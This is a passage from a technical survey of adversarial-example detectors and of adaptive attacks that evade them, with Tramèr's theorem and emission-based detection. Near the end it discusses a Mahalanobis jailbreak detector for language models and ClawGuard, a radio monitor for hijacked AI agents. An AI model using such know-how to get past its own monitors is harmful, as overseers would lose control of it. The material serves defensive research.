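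Real layers have many more features, and Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for treating them as Gaussian. If each class's features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, as they more or less admit, so a trained softmax classifier might not have Gaussian features. Their support for the assumption is mostly empirical. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features gave about the same accuracy as the original classifier.

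The full detector also nudges each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which raises the scores of normal inputs more than those of abnormal ones. When a CIFAR-10 model was shown house numbers, the nudge raised the detection rate from 54.5% to 92.3% at a false positive rate of 5%. The detector also computes a score at each of several layers and combines the scores with weights from a logistic regression.

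On a 34-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, the detector's ROC-AUC was above 0.99 for FGSM and BIM, 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.96 for C&W, all static attacks. In the same test, LID scored 0.82 against C&W, compared with the 0.99 its designers had reported on a smaller network. Kernel density combined with the highest softmax probability scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. *GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) later tested LID on the type of network its designers had used and got 0.99 again. The published figures therefore seem to depend on the network as well as the detector, and may not carry over to another network even when the attacks are the same.

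### Agreement between layers

Katzir and Elovici based a detector on their crossing argument. They train a nearest-neighbour classifier on each layer's activations, so every input yields a sequence of labels, such as cat, cat, dog, dog. They estimate from normal images how often the label changes from one layer to the next, and flag inputs whose sequences are improbable. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.95 against C&W on CIFAR-10.

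*NIC* (Shiqing Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the more elaborate version, neural-network invariant checking. (Xingjun Ma led the work on LID.) It adapts two checks from software security, where a monitor can check that a program's variables stay within a permitted range and that control passes only between permitted instructions.

NIC trains a one-class support vector machine on the values at each layer. This classifier is trained only on normal examples and learns a boundary around them. The boundary has to be flexible. On one MNIST model, a straight boundary caught 22% of FGSM examples, while a curved one caught all of them.

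For the transitions, the natural approach would be to model the activations of two consecutive layers together. But one of the networks had a layer of 802,816 neurons, and no realistic amount of data would fill a space of that size. NIC instead cuts the network after layer $l$, attaches a new softmax layer with weights $W_l$ and $b_l$, and trains only that layer to predict the class from the activations $h_l(x)$:

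$$D_l(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_l\,h_l(x)+b_l\big).$$

Another one-class classifier then learns which pairs $(D_l(x),D_{l+1}(x))$ are usual. A change in prediction from bat to bird between consecutive layers is plausible, since both have wings, but a change from dog to bird is not. A final one-class classifier combines all the results.

Both checks are necessary because different attacks affect the activations differently. Making a small change to every pixel shifts the values in the first few layers, where most neurons are active even without an attack. If an attack instead changes a few pixels a lot, most values stay the same, but an unusual set of neurons activates in later layers.

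NIC detected every gradient-based static attack on three MNIST models with false positive rates of at most 3.8%. On two CIFAR-10 models it detected at least 91% of each attack, with false positive rates of 3.8% and 4.2%. It caught all the FGSM examples on those models, most of which feature squeezing misses. Detection on ImageNet was mostly above 90%, but NIC also flagged between 7.2% and 14.6% of benign images, which would be too many for most uses. The checks added less than 10% to the running time of the small models and up to 28% to that of the large ones.

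### Gradient norms

A gradient shows how strongly the loss would react if the weights changed. Lust and Condurache reasoned that this reaction should be larger when the network's answer is wrong. Their detector, GraN, takes the predicted label $y$ for the image $x$, blurs the image slightly to get $\tilde x$, and computes the loss that the network would incur if $y$ were the correct label for $\tilde x$. It then adds up the absolute values of the gradient for the weights $\theta_i$ of each layer:

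$$v_i(x)=\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\big\|_1,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

A logistic regression turns these $n$ numbers into a probability that the classification is wrong.

Part of this signal is already in the outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the backward pass starts from the difference between the probabilities for $\tilde x$ and a vector with 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. In the feature-squeezing example, the model labelled the altered cat a dog. If blurring that image gives (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) for cat, dog and ship, the difference is (0.71, −0.76, 0.05), and its absolute values add up to 1.52. For the unaltered dog, with (0.09, 0.88, 0.03), they add up to 0.24. The gradient at the last layer is this difference multiplied by the last hidden activations, so GraN already includes something close to the feature-squeezing score. Only the gradients at earlier layers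 can add much that an output-only detector lacks.

Against static C&W attacks, GraN reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 0.92 on MNIST, where LID did better. Its main advantage is efficiency. On CIFAR-10, it needed 35 parameters beyond the classifier's own, compared with 307,266 for LID, and about 0.5% of LID's running time. It also detected the classifier's ordinary mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, so an alarm suggests an error but not necessarily an attack.

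Adversarial examples do not always have large gradients, however. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) found larger gradient norms for adversarial inputs under every attack it examined except the long version of BIM, which produced smaller ones. This fits the dropout result, since a network with very high confidence in its wrong answer has little loss left to reduce. GraN still scored 0.997 against this attack on CIFAR-10, perhaps because blurring reduces the false confidence.

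Training on known attacks is another weakness, and *AdvCheck* (2023) tries to avoid it. Its detector learns from the gradients of normal images and of images that the network misclassifies after random noise is added, on the assumption that noise covers more kinds of perturbation than any one attack. That assumption is doubtful because networks respond so differently to noise and to designed perturbations.

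### What happened when attackers aimed at the detector

Nearly all the figures above come from static attacks. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' two scores. Static C&W examples alone showed that six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. One of these six used a classifier on each hidden layer and accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. Katzir and Elovici describe its false positive rate in that test as very high.

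Carlini and Wagner then designed a separate loss function for each detector, which penalised both detection and correct classification. The resulting attacks evaded all ten detectors. Five detectors had added no robustness and three only a little, while two made a real difference only on simple datasets. Dropout uncertainty was one of the detectors that made evasion harder on MNIST, because the attacker had to change the digits more. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten detectors forced changes that a person could see.

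Even on MNIST, evading detection often took only a slightly larger perturbation. One defence, which gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial images, had caught nearly all static C&W examples. The adaptive attack succeeded against it every time, with the average $L_2$ perturbation rising from 2.05 to 2.26.

These results depended on the choice of loss function. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. Their warning is relevant to the first adaptive test of LID, in which Xingjun Ma's team had earlier added a penalty for high LID to the C&W objective. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed on all 1,000 images from each dataset. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images.

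The attack penalised LID at only one layer, even when the detector read all of them. It also searched for the weight on the adversarial terms only between $10^{-3}$ and $10^6$. The NIC paper used the same range in an adaptive attack on its own detector, and that attack also failed every time. With the limits removed, it succeeded on 97% of images. A 100% failure rate within that range is therefore weak evidence for either detector.

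Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) later found, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network and that its performance depended on the confidence setting of the C&W attack. Both problems can occur even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven, including LID. Some defences obfuscate gradients, making them useless to the attacker, so a standard attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. LID plausibly does this, since the set of nearest neighbours can change abruptly as the image changes.

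NIC held up better in its designers' own tests. For the adaptive test, they trained three detectors on randomly transformed activations and took a majority vote. Successful attacks had an average $L_2$ perturbation of 3.98 on MNIST, about 1.4 times what feature squeezing required, and 2.76 on CIFAR-10. Many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable to a person. Finding a successful adversarial image took about 420 seconds against a single detector and 1,200 against three, compared with about one second for an undefended model. The extra time matters little to an attacker who needs one image, but the larger perturbation is a real gain. However, a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation, and the history of LID suggests caution about tests that designers run on their own detectors.

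Detectors based on gradient size have a similar record. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested a simpler detector than GraN. This detector flags an image when the size of the model's gradient with respect to the pixels exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96% of PGD examples and all C&W examples, with a false positive rate of 6%. It caught only 22% of examples from a version of C&W that also kept the gradient small, though the median perturbation rose from 0.34 to 0.81. GraN also depends on gradient size and may share this weakness, but its evaluation included no adaptive attack.

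The standard adaptive attack adds the classifier's loss and the detector's loss together, but progress on one can undo progress on the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general attack that improves one objective at a time, in directions that leave the other roughly unchanged. It reduced both the model's accuracy and the detection rate to 0% against four detectors that were then state of the art.

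Under adaptive attack, these four detectors lost all their detections, as did five of the ten tested in 2017. NIC, the pixel-gradient threshold and dropout uncertainty on MNIST lost most of theirs, but evading them required larger changes to the image. No detector in these tests came close to its static detection rate against a well-designed adaptive attack, and a theorem in the next section explains part of the reason.

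### The Mahalanobis distance in 2026

The older statistics are still used on newer models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to the internal representations of language models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The detector fits one average and one covariance matrix to the representations of prompts that are not jailbreaks, including openly harmful ones, and flags any prompt whose representation is too far from the average.

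Lee and colleagues scored each layer separately and added the results. The newer detector puts measurements from different layers into a single vector, so its covariance matrix also records how the layers usually vary together. As with the input at $(8,4)$, a prompt can stand out because its combination of values is unusual, even if no single value would be flagged. The matrix is hard to estimate reliably, so the method uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

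The same paper introduces adversarial prompts called JB-GCG, which lie well apart from the legitimate ones, and the detector also works on several other types of jailbreak. But the detector was built because of this separation, so catching JB-GCG prompts is not an adaptive test. To test the detector as severely as Carlini and Wagner tested kernel density, an attack would also have to keep the Mahalanobis distance small.

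## Why an extra signal need not stop an attacker who knows the detector

For a fixed collection of inputs, a detector with more information can in principle do at least as well as one with less. For example, a network computes its outputs $p$ from its hidden activations $h$ by some function $g$, so a detector that reads $h$ can compute $g(h)$ and apply any rule about $p$. At any false positive rate, the best possible detector that reads activations therefore catches at least as many adversarial inputs as the best possible output-only detector.

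The activations are in turn a function of the input, so by the same argument they add no information about the image, and the best possible detector would need only the image. Reading a hidden layer can still help in practice, because the network has already done most of the processing and a simple rule that would fail on raw pixels may work on the activations.

This argument assumes that the inputs stay the same whichever detector the defender installs. An adaptive attacker chooses the input afterwards. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and detectors $D_1,\dots,D_k$, where $D_i=1$ means an alarm, that attacker needs a member of the set

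$$E(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,\ C(x')\ne y,\ D_1(x')=\dots=D_k(x')=0\}.$$

Let $E(x)$ be the set of inputs within the attacker's budget around $x$ that the model misclassifies and every detector accepts. Adding a detector can remove inputs from $E(x)$ but cannot add any, and it fully protects $x$ only if it leaves the set empty.

A detection rate measured on static attacks is weak evidence about whether any input can both fool the model and pass the detector. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photo fool the model and the detector flags 990 of them. The detector catches 99% of attackers who pick a version at random, but none who know which ten it accepts. Real attackers have far more candidates to choose from. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can move by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ altered images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

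The defender also cannot keep adding detectors until no attack gets through, because each one has its own false alarms. Five detectors, each with a false positive rate of 2%, can together flag up to 10% of benign inputs.

### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compared the difficulty of making $E(x)$ empty with that of building a classifier that small changes cannot fool, a problem researchers understand better. He treats the model and its detector as one system $f$ that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either returns the correct label or rejects. A robust classifier cannot reject, so it must label the image and every altered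 version within $\varepsilon$ correctly.

His theorem is that any system robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least the same share of images. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ rejects, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for some $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and return the label of $x'$. If there is none, guess.

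To see why this works, take an image $x$ on which $f$ is robust at $\varepsilon$, and let the attacker move it by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may return some other input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

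$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so $f$, which accepted $x'$, must have labelled it correctly too. The new classifier is therefore right in every case.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

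The proof holds however $f$ reaches its decision. A detector that reads every activation and gradient in the network still computes a function of the input, so the theorem covers it. But the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore doesn't cover adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that cover part of a scene, because two patches in opposite corners do not combine into one larger patch.

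This classifier is impractical to run because searching everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image is intractable for a deep network, so the theorem does not rule out a good detector. Tramèr replies that a lack of computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and make their errors on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. His construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so a robust detector would be about as surprising as a classifier robust at half the distance. He admits that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power could make classifiers more robust, so this part of the argument rests on a judgement about the field rather than a proof.

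Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector also needs an intractable search, and it rejects many unaltered images, because its accuracy on clean images can be as low as the original classifier's accuracy under attack. Leaving computation aside, allowing a classifier to reject inputs can at most double the distance at which it is robust.

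Defences with a mathematical guarantee closely match this factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier is provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. At double those distances, the classifier reaches 33% and the detector 32%.

### What the published detection rates would imply

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he estimated their claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the percentages of false positives, missed attacks and the model's ordinary mistakes from 100%. This can count one image twice, so it tends to understate the claimed accuracy. He then compared each claim with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows six detectors described in earlier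 sections.

| Detector | Data and distance $\varepsilon$ | Claimed accuracy at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Noise-shift test | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
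| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The 96% for NIC looks too high. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 4%, so 96% would require no missed attacks and no ordinary mistakes.

Classifiers have improved since, though less than one might expect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with a standard set of four attacks. The best accuracies under attack were 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. All three belong to models that *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) modified after training. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024.

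These records use different distances from Tramèr's, but a model's accuracy under attack cannot rise as the permitted distance grows. The Mahalanobis detector's claim implies 81% at 10/255, and no listed model exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255. The gap at 10/255 is probably much wider, since the accuracy of a small network tested by Amini and colleagues fell from 49% at 8/255 to 37% at 10/255. The claims for three other detectors in the survey also exceed the 2026 records, including one from Hendrycks and Gimpel that implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255. NIC's ImageNet claim, however, may now be achievable. It implies 68% at 1/255, and the best listed model scores 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on unaltered images.

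In the survey, Tramèr treats the reported detection rates as estimates of the worst case. This may attribute claims to the designers that they did not make, since most of them tested only static attacks. However, a reader who wants protection would have to interpret the rates the same way, and the comparison shows that this interpretation is usually untenable.

The comparison sometimes also shows that an adaptive test was weak. One detector in the survey had good reported results on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often turn the image into an ordinary example of another digit, which no detector should flag.

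Passing the comparison is weak evidence that a detector can withstand an adaptive attack. The claim for the noise-shift test was modest enough to pass, even though an adaptive attack had already reduced the test's detection rate to zero.

### How much a hundred signals cost the attacker

The theorem concerns what is possible in principle. A linear model shows why many extra signals may make an attack only slightly harder, even though each gives the attacker one more quantity to control.

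Suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ has $d=3{,}072$ values. The shortest route to the other class, in $L_2$ distance, runs along $w$ and has length

$$r=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Now suppose the defender monitors 100 further signals, each a weighted sum $a_i\cdot x$ with random weights. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the defender knows every signal's value for the unaltered image and raises an alarm if any value changes at all. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must find a perturbation $\delta$ with $a_i\cdot\delta=0$ for all 100 signals.

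The way to do this is to remove from $w$ the part that the signals can register and move along what is left. If the signals account for a share $\rho^2$ of the squared length of $w$, the perturbation has to grow by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

For random signals, $\rho^2$ averages $100/3{,}072$, or 3.3%, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.7% larger. In about 95% of random draws, the increase is between 1.2% and 2.1%.

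Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that confining a perturbation to $m$ random dimensions out of $d$ raises the size needed to fool the classifier by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d/m}$. The defender's 100 signals leave the attacker 2,972 dimensions.

| Signals held constant | Increase in the smallest perturbation |
|---|---|
| 100 random signals | × 1.017 |
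| 1,536 random signals (half of all dimensions) | × 1.41 |
| 3,041 random signals (99%) | × 10 |
| one signal with a cosine of 0.5 to $w$ | × 1.15 |
| one signal with a cosine of 0.9 to $w$ | × 2.3 |
| one signal with a cosine of 0.99 to $w$ | × 7.1 |

Fawzi and colleagues remark that even the tenfold increase may be too small to see in complex images. The lower half of the table shows that a signal's alignment with the class evidence does matter. A single signal with a cosine of 0.9 to that evidence increases the perturbation the attacker needs as much as about 2,490 random signals do.

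But such a signal is hard to use, because a real defender doesn't know its value for the unaltered image, only its normal range for the predicted class. A signal aligned with the evidence for "dog" naturally differs between dogs and cats, so an attacker who makes a cat image classify as a dog only has to move the signal to a value typical of dogs. The signal stops the attack only if small changes to the image cannot move it there. But then it is already a robust way to tell cats from dogs, which Tramèr's theorem suggests is hard to get.

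Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi and colleagues extended their rule to class boundaries with small curvature and found that it predicted measurements on deep networks very accurately. Their restrictions were still random and linear, whereas a detector's designer chooses signals deliberately, and hidden activations depend on the image in complicated ways. The example is a reason to distrust the number of signals as a measure of a detector's strength, but it can't be used to estimate how strong any particular detector is.

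### Noise, secrecy and missing gradients

A power or emission trace contains measurement noise, so the attacker can't know exactly what the detector will record. Tramèr assumes for simplicity that the system gives a fixed answer to each input, but he states that the results extend easily to randomised systems. With noise, each altered input has some probability of both fooling the model and escaping detection. That probability still depends on the input, so the attacker can try to find an input that maximises it.

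Noise also makes attacks harder for the defender to detect. Suppose a signal is normally distributed for benign inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and a static attack shifts it upwards by 3. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate then catches 91% of attacks. With added measurement noise as large as the natural variation, the defender has to raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, and the detection rate falls to 68%. An attacker who doesn't shift the signal is caught 5% of the time in both cases, the same rate as for benign inputs.

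Noise helps the defender to the extent that it makes the signal harder to study. An attacker who owns the same device can cut the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 repeated measurements. Random choices inside a detector gave similarly limited protection in earlier tests, where attackers prepared for several random settings at once. However, Tramèr lists it as an open question whether randomness at test time can make a model more robust.

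The proof still holds if the detector is secret. It defines robustness as no input within the distance succeeding, and an input in $E(x)$ exists whether or not anyone knows how to find it. A defender who relies on secrecy gives up on the worst case and assumes that real attackers will not find such an input. That may be reasonable, but it depends on how much the inputs that succeed against the secret detector overlap with those that succeed against detectors an attacker could train. For MagNet, they overlapped almost completely.

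Even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector may evade it. In the linear example, if each of the 100 random signals has weights of unit length, an attack that ignores them moves each one by about 1/55 of the perturbation's length. Ordinary differences between photographs could easily hide a change that small.

Some signals have no useful gradient because they involve a sharp threshold or a physical device that can't be differentiated. The theorem still holds, since it concerns whether evasive inputs exist, not how an attacker finds them. An attacker can search for them with methods that need no gradients, or replace the step that blocks gradients with a smooth substitute. Carlini and Wagner concluded from the ten detectors they tested that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not, and the lack of a gradient does not make a property intrinsic.

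The evaluation of MeanSparse, which is not a detector, shows how to test for this problem. MeanSparse replaces any activation close to its average with the average, which makes the gradient zero there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and that the masking could explain some of the improvement, so they ran two checks on a small CIFAR-10 network.

- An attack that uses no gradients left the original network with 57.4% accuracy and the modified one with 61.5%.
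- Ordinary PGD left them with 51.6% and 55.5%. An adaptive version, which avoided relying on the activations that MeanSparse blocks, reduced the second figure only to 55.3%.

The improvement of about four points therefore seems mostly real, at least on this network. The adaptive attack still followed the masked model's gradients, so an attack with a smooth substitute would have been a stricter test. Few designers have tested their own detectors even this thoroughly.

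### Information that the input does not determine

The remaining option is a signal that depends on a quantity $z$ that the attacker's input does not determine, such as a second camera's view of the same road. The system's answer is then $f(x,z)$ instead of $f(x)$.

The proof still works after this change. Holding $z$ fixed and repeating the same steps gives a classifier that also takes $z$ as input and is robust at half the distance. But such a classifier would no longer necessarily be surprising. Tramèr is sceptical because years of attempts to build robust classifiers that use only the altered image have failed, and those failures are not evidence about a classifier with a second, unaltered view. If the other camera shows a clear stop sign, the system could ignore the tampered image and still be right.

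How much the extra signal $z$ helps depends on how closely it is tied to the correct answer and on whether the attacker can change it too. If the attacker controls both cameras, the pair $(x,z)$ is just a longer input, and the theorem applies to it as it did to $x$. A record of earlier queries contains no second view of the object, so it cannot supply the correct answer as a second camera can.

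## Detection from electromagnetic emissions

A defender can record a chip's electromagnetic emissions from outside the device, without access to the model's weights, its activations or even the images it classifies. However, the emissions don't give the defender an independent view of the scene, as a second camera would.

Ding and colleagues built EMShepherd for defenders who can't inspect the model or its inputs. In medical diagnosis, one of their examples, the supplier may keep the model secret, and the patients' scans are private. The detector receives only the predicted label and a trace of the chip's emissions. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to the model and knows its training data. The defender must be able to place a probe next to the chip, which rules out models that run in somebody else's cloud. They knew of no earlier detector of adversarial examples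 that used a hardware signal.

### From trace to alarm

In the experiments, the model ran on a commercial neural-network accelerator implemented on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The accelerator ran at 150 MHz and could do up to 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. A probe with an amplifier picked up the emissions, and an oscilloscope recorded one trace per image.

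Each trace contains bursts of strong emission. EMShepherd filters out frequencies far from 150 MHz and separates the bursts into segments. The number of bursts depends on the model and the accelerator but not on the image, so the third segment, for example, always covers the same part of the computation. The defender doesn't need to know which layer a segment covers.

EMShepherd then turns each segment into a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. The method is a short-time Fourier transform. It slides a window of, say, 256 samples along the segment in steps of 128 and measures the frequencies in each window:

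$$S_m(t,f)=\Big|\sum_{n=0}^{255} w(n)\,B_m(n+128t)\,e^{-2\pi i f n/256}\Big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th segment, $w$ is a weighting that fades out the edges of the window, $t$ indexes the windows and $f$ indexes the frequency bands. EMShepherd keeps only 15 bands around 150 MHz, where most of the energy is. If the oscilloscope samples at 2 GHz, a window lasts 128 nanoseconds, or about 19 clock cycles, in which the accelerator can do about 30,000 operations. A spectrogram therefore shows only the combined activity of many neurons.

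Information about the class survives this blurring. Ding and colleagues recorded traces for two classes of image and computed a t-statistic at every point, comparing the difference between the two averages with the random variation. It peaked at 173 in the spectrograms, 163 in the raw traces and 152 in a single spectrum of the whole trace. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) gives 4.5 as the usual threshold for declaring that a device leaks. However, the statistic grows with the number of traces, so a large value doesn't mean that one trace is enough to tell the classes apart.

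For each segment, a separate convolutional network learns to predict the image's class from the spectrogram. EMShepherd joins the raw scores of all $M$ networks into one vector, $\ell=(L_1,\dots,L_M)$. The individual predictions don't have to be right. For one sneaker, the first network chose the correct class with confidence 0.88 and the last with 0.49. If sneakers usually produce such a drop, an input labelled "sneaker" that doesn't produce it is suspicious.

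The last stage learns what is usual for each class. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the vector to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\ell)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first part of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, grows when the compressed numbers depart from a Gaussian distribution. EMShepherd has one autoencoder per class. It uses the one for the predicted label and raises an alarm if the loss exceeds that class's threshold. The segment networks and the autoencoders train only on benign traces.

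Suppose there are two segments and three classes (trouser, sandal and bag), and ordinary trousers give a joined vector of about (6, 1, 0, 4, 2, 1). An attacker alters a photo of a sandal so that the model labels it "trouser", and the model's emissions give (1, 5, 0, 2, 3, 2). The trouser autoencoder can only produce vectors typical of trousers, so it might return (5.5, 1.2, 0.2, 3.8, 2, 1) in both cases. The squared error is about 0.4 for the real trousers and 40 for the sandal.

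The design resembles NIC's checks on successive layers, but EMShepherd works from outside the chip, with much blurrier data.

### Results on clothing images

Most of the tests used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing. LeNet-5 classified 91.2% of the pictures correctly. The networks for the first six segments identified the class from the emissions alone with 56% to 70% accuracy. The next six were 10% to 38% accurate, and accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, for several segments from the fully connected layers. Ding and colleagues used only the segments from the convolutional layers for detection.

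The test used five static attacks: C&W, DeepFool and three versions of PGD. It had 9,000 adversarial images for each target class, 1,000 from each of the nine other classes. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Class the attacker aimed for | Model's own F1 for the class | Accuracy of first segment's network | PGD ($L_2$) detected | C&W detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
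| T-shirt (class 0) | 0.84 | 58% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Coat (class 4) | 0.83 | 49% | 67.4% | 100% |
| Shirt (class 6) | 0.70 | 35% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| The other seven | above 0.9 | 55–92% | 99.5–100% | 100% |

Ding and colleagues summarise this as 94% on average. Their figures by class average 93.8% for C&W and 91.0% for PGD. If attacks were rare, a false positive rate of 10% would mean that nearly all alarms were false.

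The averages also obscure the detector's weakness against attacks aimed at "shirt", which escape about a third of the time even though the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model, which confuses shirts with T-shirts, pullovers and coats. A third of the images aimed at "shirt" started out in one of those three classes, so those may be the ones the detector misses. The paper doesn't break down its results by original class, though, and the explanation doesn't fit well with the detector catching every PGD example aimed at "pullover".

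Detection also depended on the kind of perturbation. For images aimed at "T-shirt", F1 was 0.95 for the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ versions of PGD but 0.82 for the $L_2$ version. ($L_1$ adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.) Ding and colleagues suggest that an $L_1$ attack changes only a few pixels, so the emissions still look like those of the original class. They think an $L_\infty$ attack changes pixels across the whole image, so the emissions don't resemble those of any class, while an $L_2$ attack concentrates its changes around the object, so the emissions fall between those of the original class and those of the target.

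They also tested the detector on a LeNet-5 that had been retrained on FGSM examples and resisted FGSM but not C&W. The detector caught every C&W example and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other images, including 5.1% of the FGSM examples. FGSM examples count as benign here because the retrained model labels them correctly. The detector was therefore responding to something more specific than the presence of a perturbation.

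### Colour images, sampling rate and delay

The CIFAR-10 test is less convincing. The model was a seven-layer VGG-style image classifier with 90.5% accuracy. The segment networks identified the class with 42% to 49% accuracy for the first four convolutional layers and 27% for the fifth. The detector's F1 score ranged from 0.82 for images aimed at "horse" to 0.91 for "deer". These figures are for $L_1$ PGD only, which was among the easiest attacks to detect on Fashion-MNIST.

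Ding and colleagues write that detection was close to 100%, "with some false positives". One can estimate how many. They compute F1 from rates, which treats adversarial and benign inputs as equally common, so if the detector misses nothing,

$$F_1=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12\,\text{FPR}},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \text{FPR}=2\Big(\frac1{F_1}-1\Big).$$

An F1 of 0.906 then implies a false positive rate of about 21%, and 0.821 implies about 44%. The rates would be somewhat lower if the detector missed a few attacks, but still far too high for most uses.

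A low sampling rate may be part of the problem on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues varied the oscilloscope's sampling rate on Fashion-MNIST and measured the accuracy of the first segment's network. Accuracy was 68% at 20 GHz and 65% at 2 GHz, but only 32% at 1 GHz and below, even though in theory any rate above 300 MHz should capture a 150 MHz signal. They recorded the CIFAR-10 model at 1 GHz because it takes longer to run and produces longer traces.

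The detector produces its result 169 milliseconds after the model finishes. Processing the trace takes 10 milliseconds, running the segment networks takes 128 and running the autoencoder takes 31. A camera recording 30 frames a second would capture five more images in that time. Running the segment networks in parallel, or starting on each segment while the model computes the next, would shorten the delay.

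### Drift between recordings

All of these results come from recordings on one type of board, and none of the experiments tested whether a detector trained on one unit works on another. Emissions also change with temperature and surroundings. Later work in a different setting suggests that such variation can be a serious problem.

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) monitors an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, using two radio receivers placed 2 cm from the agent's laptop. The aim is to detect whether an attacker has hijacked the agent and made it run tools it shouldn't. The attacker may control the laptop's operating system and falsify its logs, but cannot reach the receivers. On 11,800 recordings, the monitor detected every attack, with a false positive rate of 1.16%.

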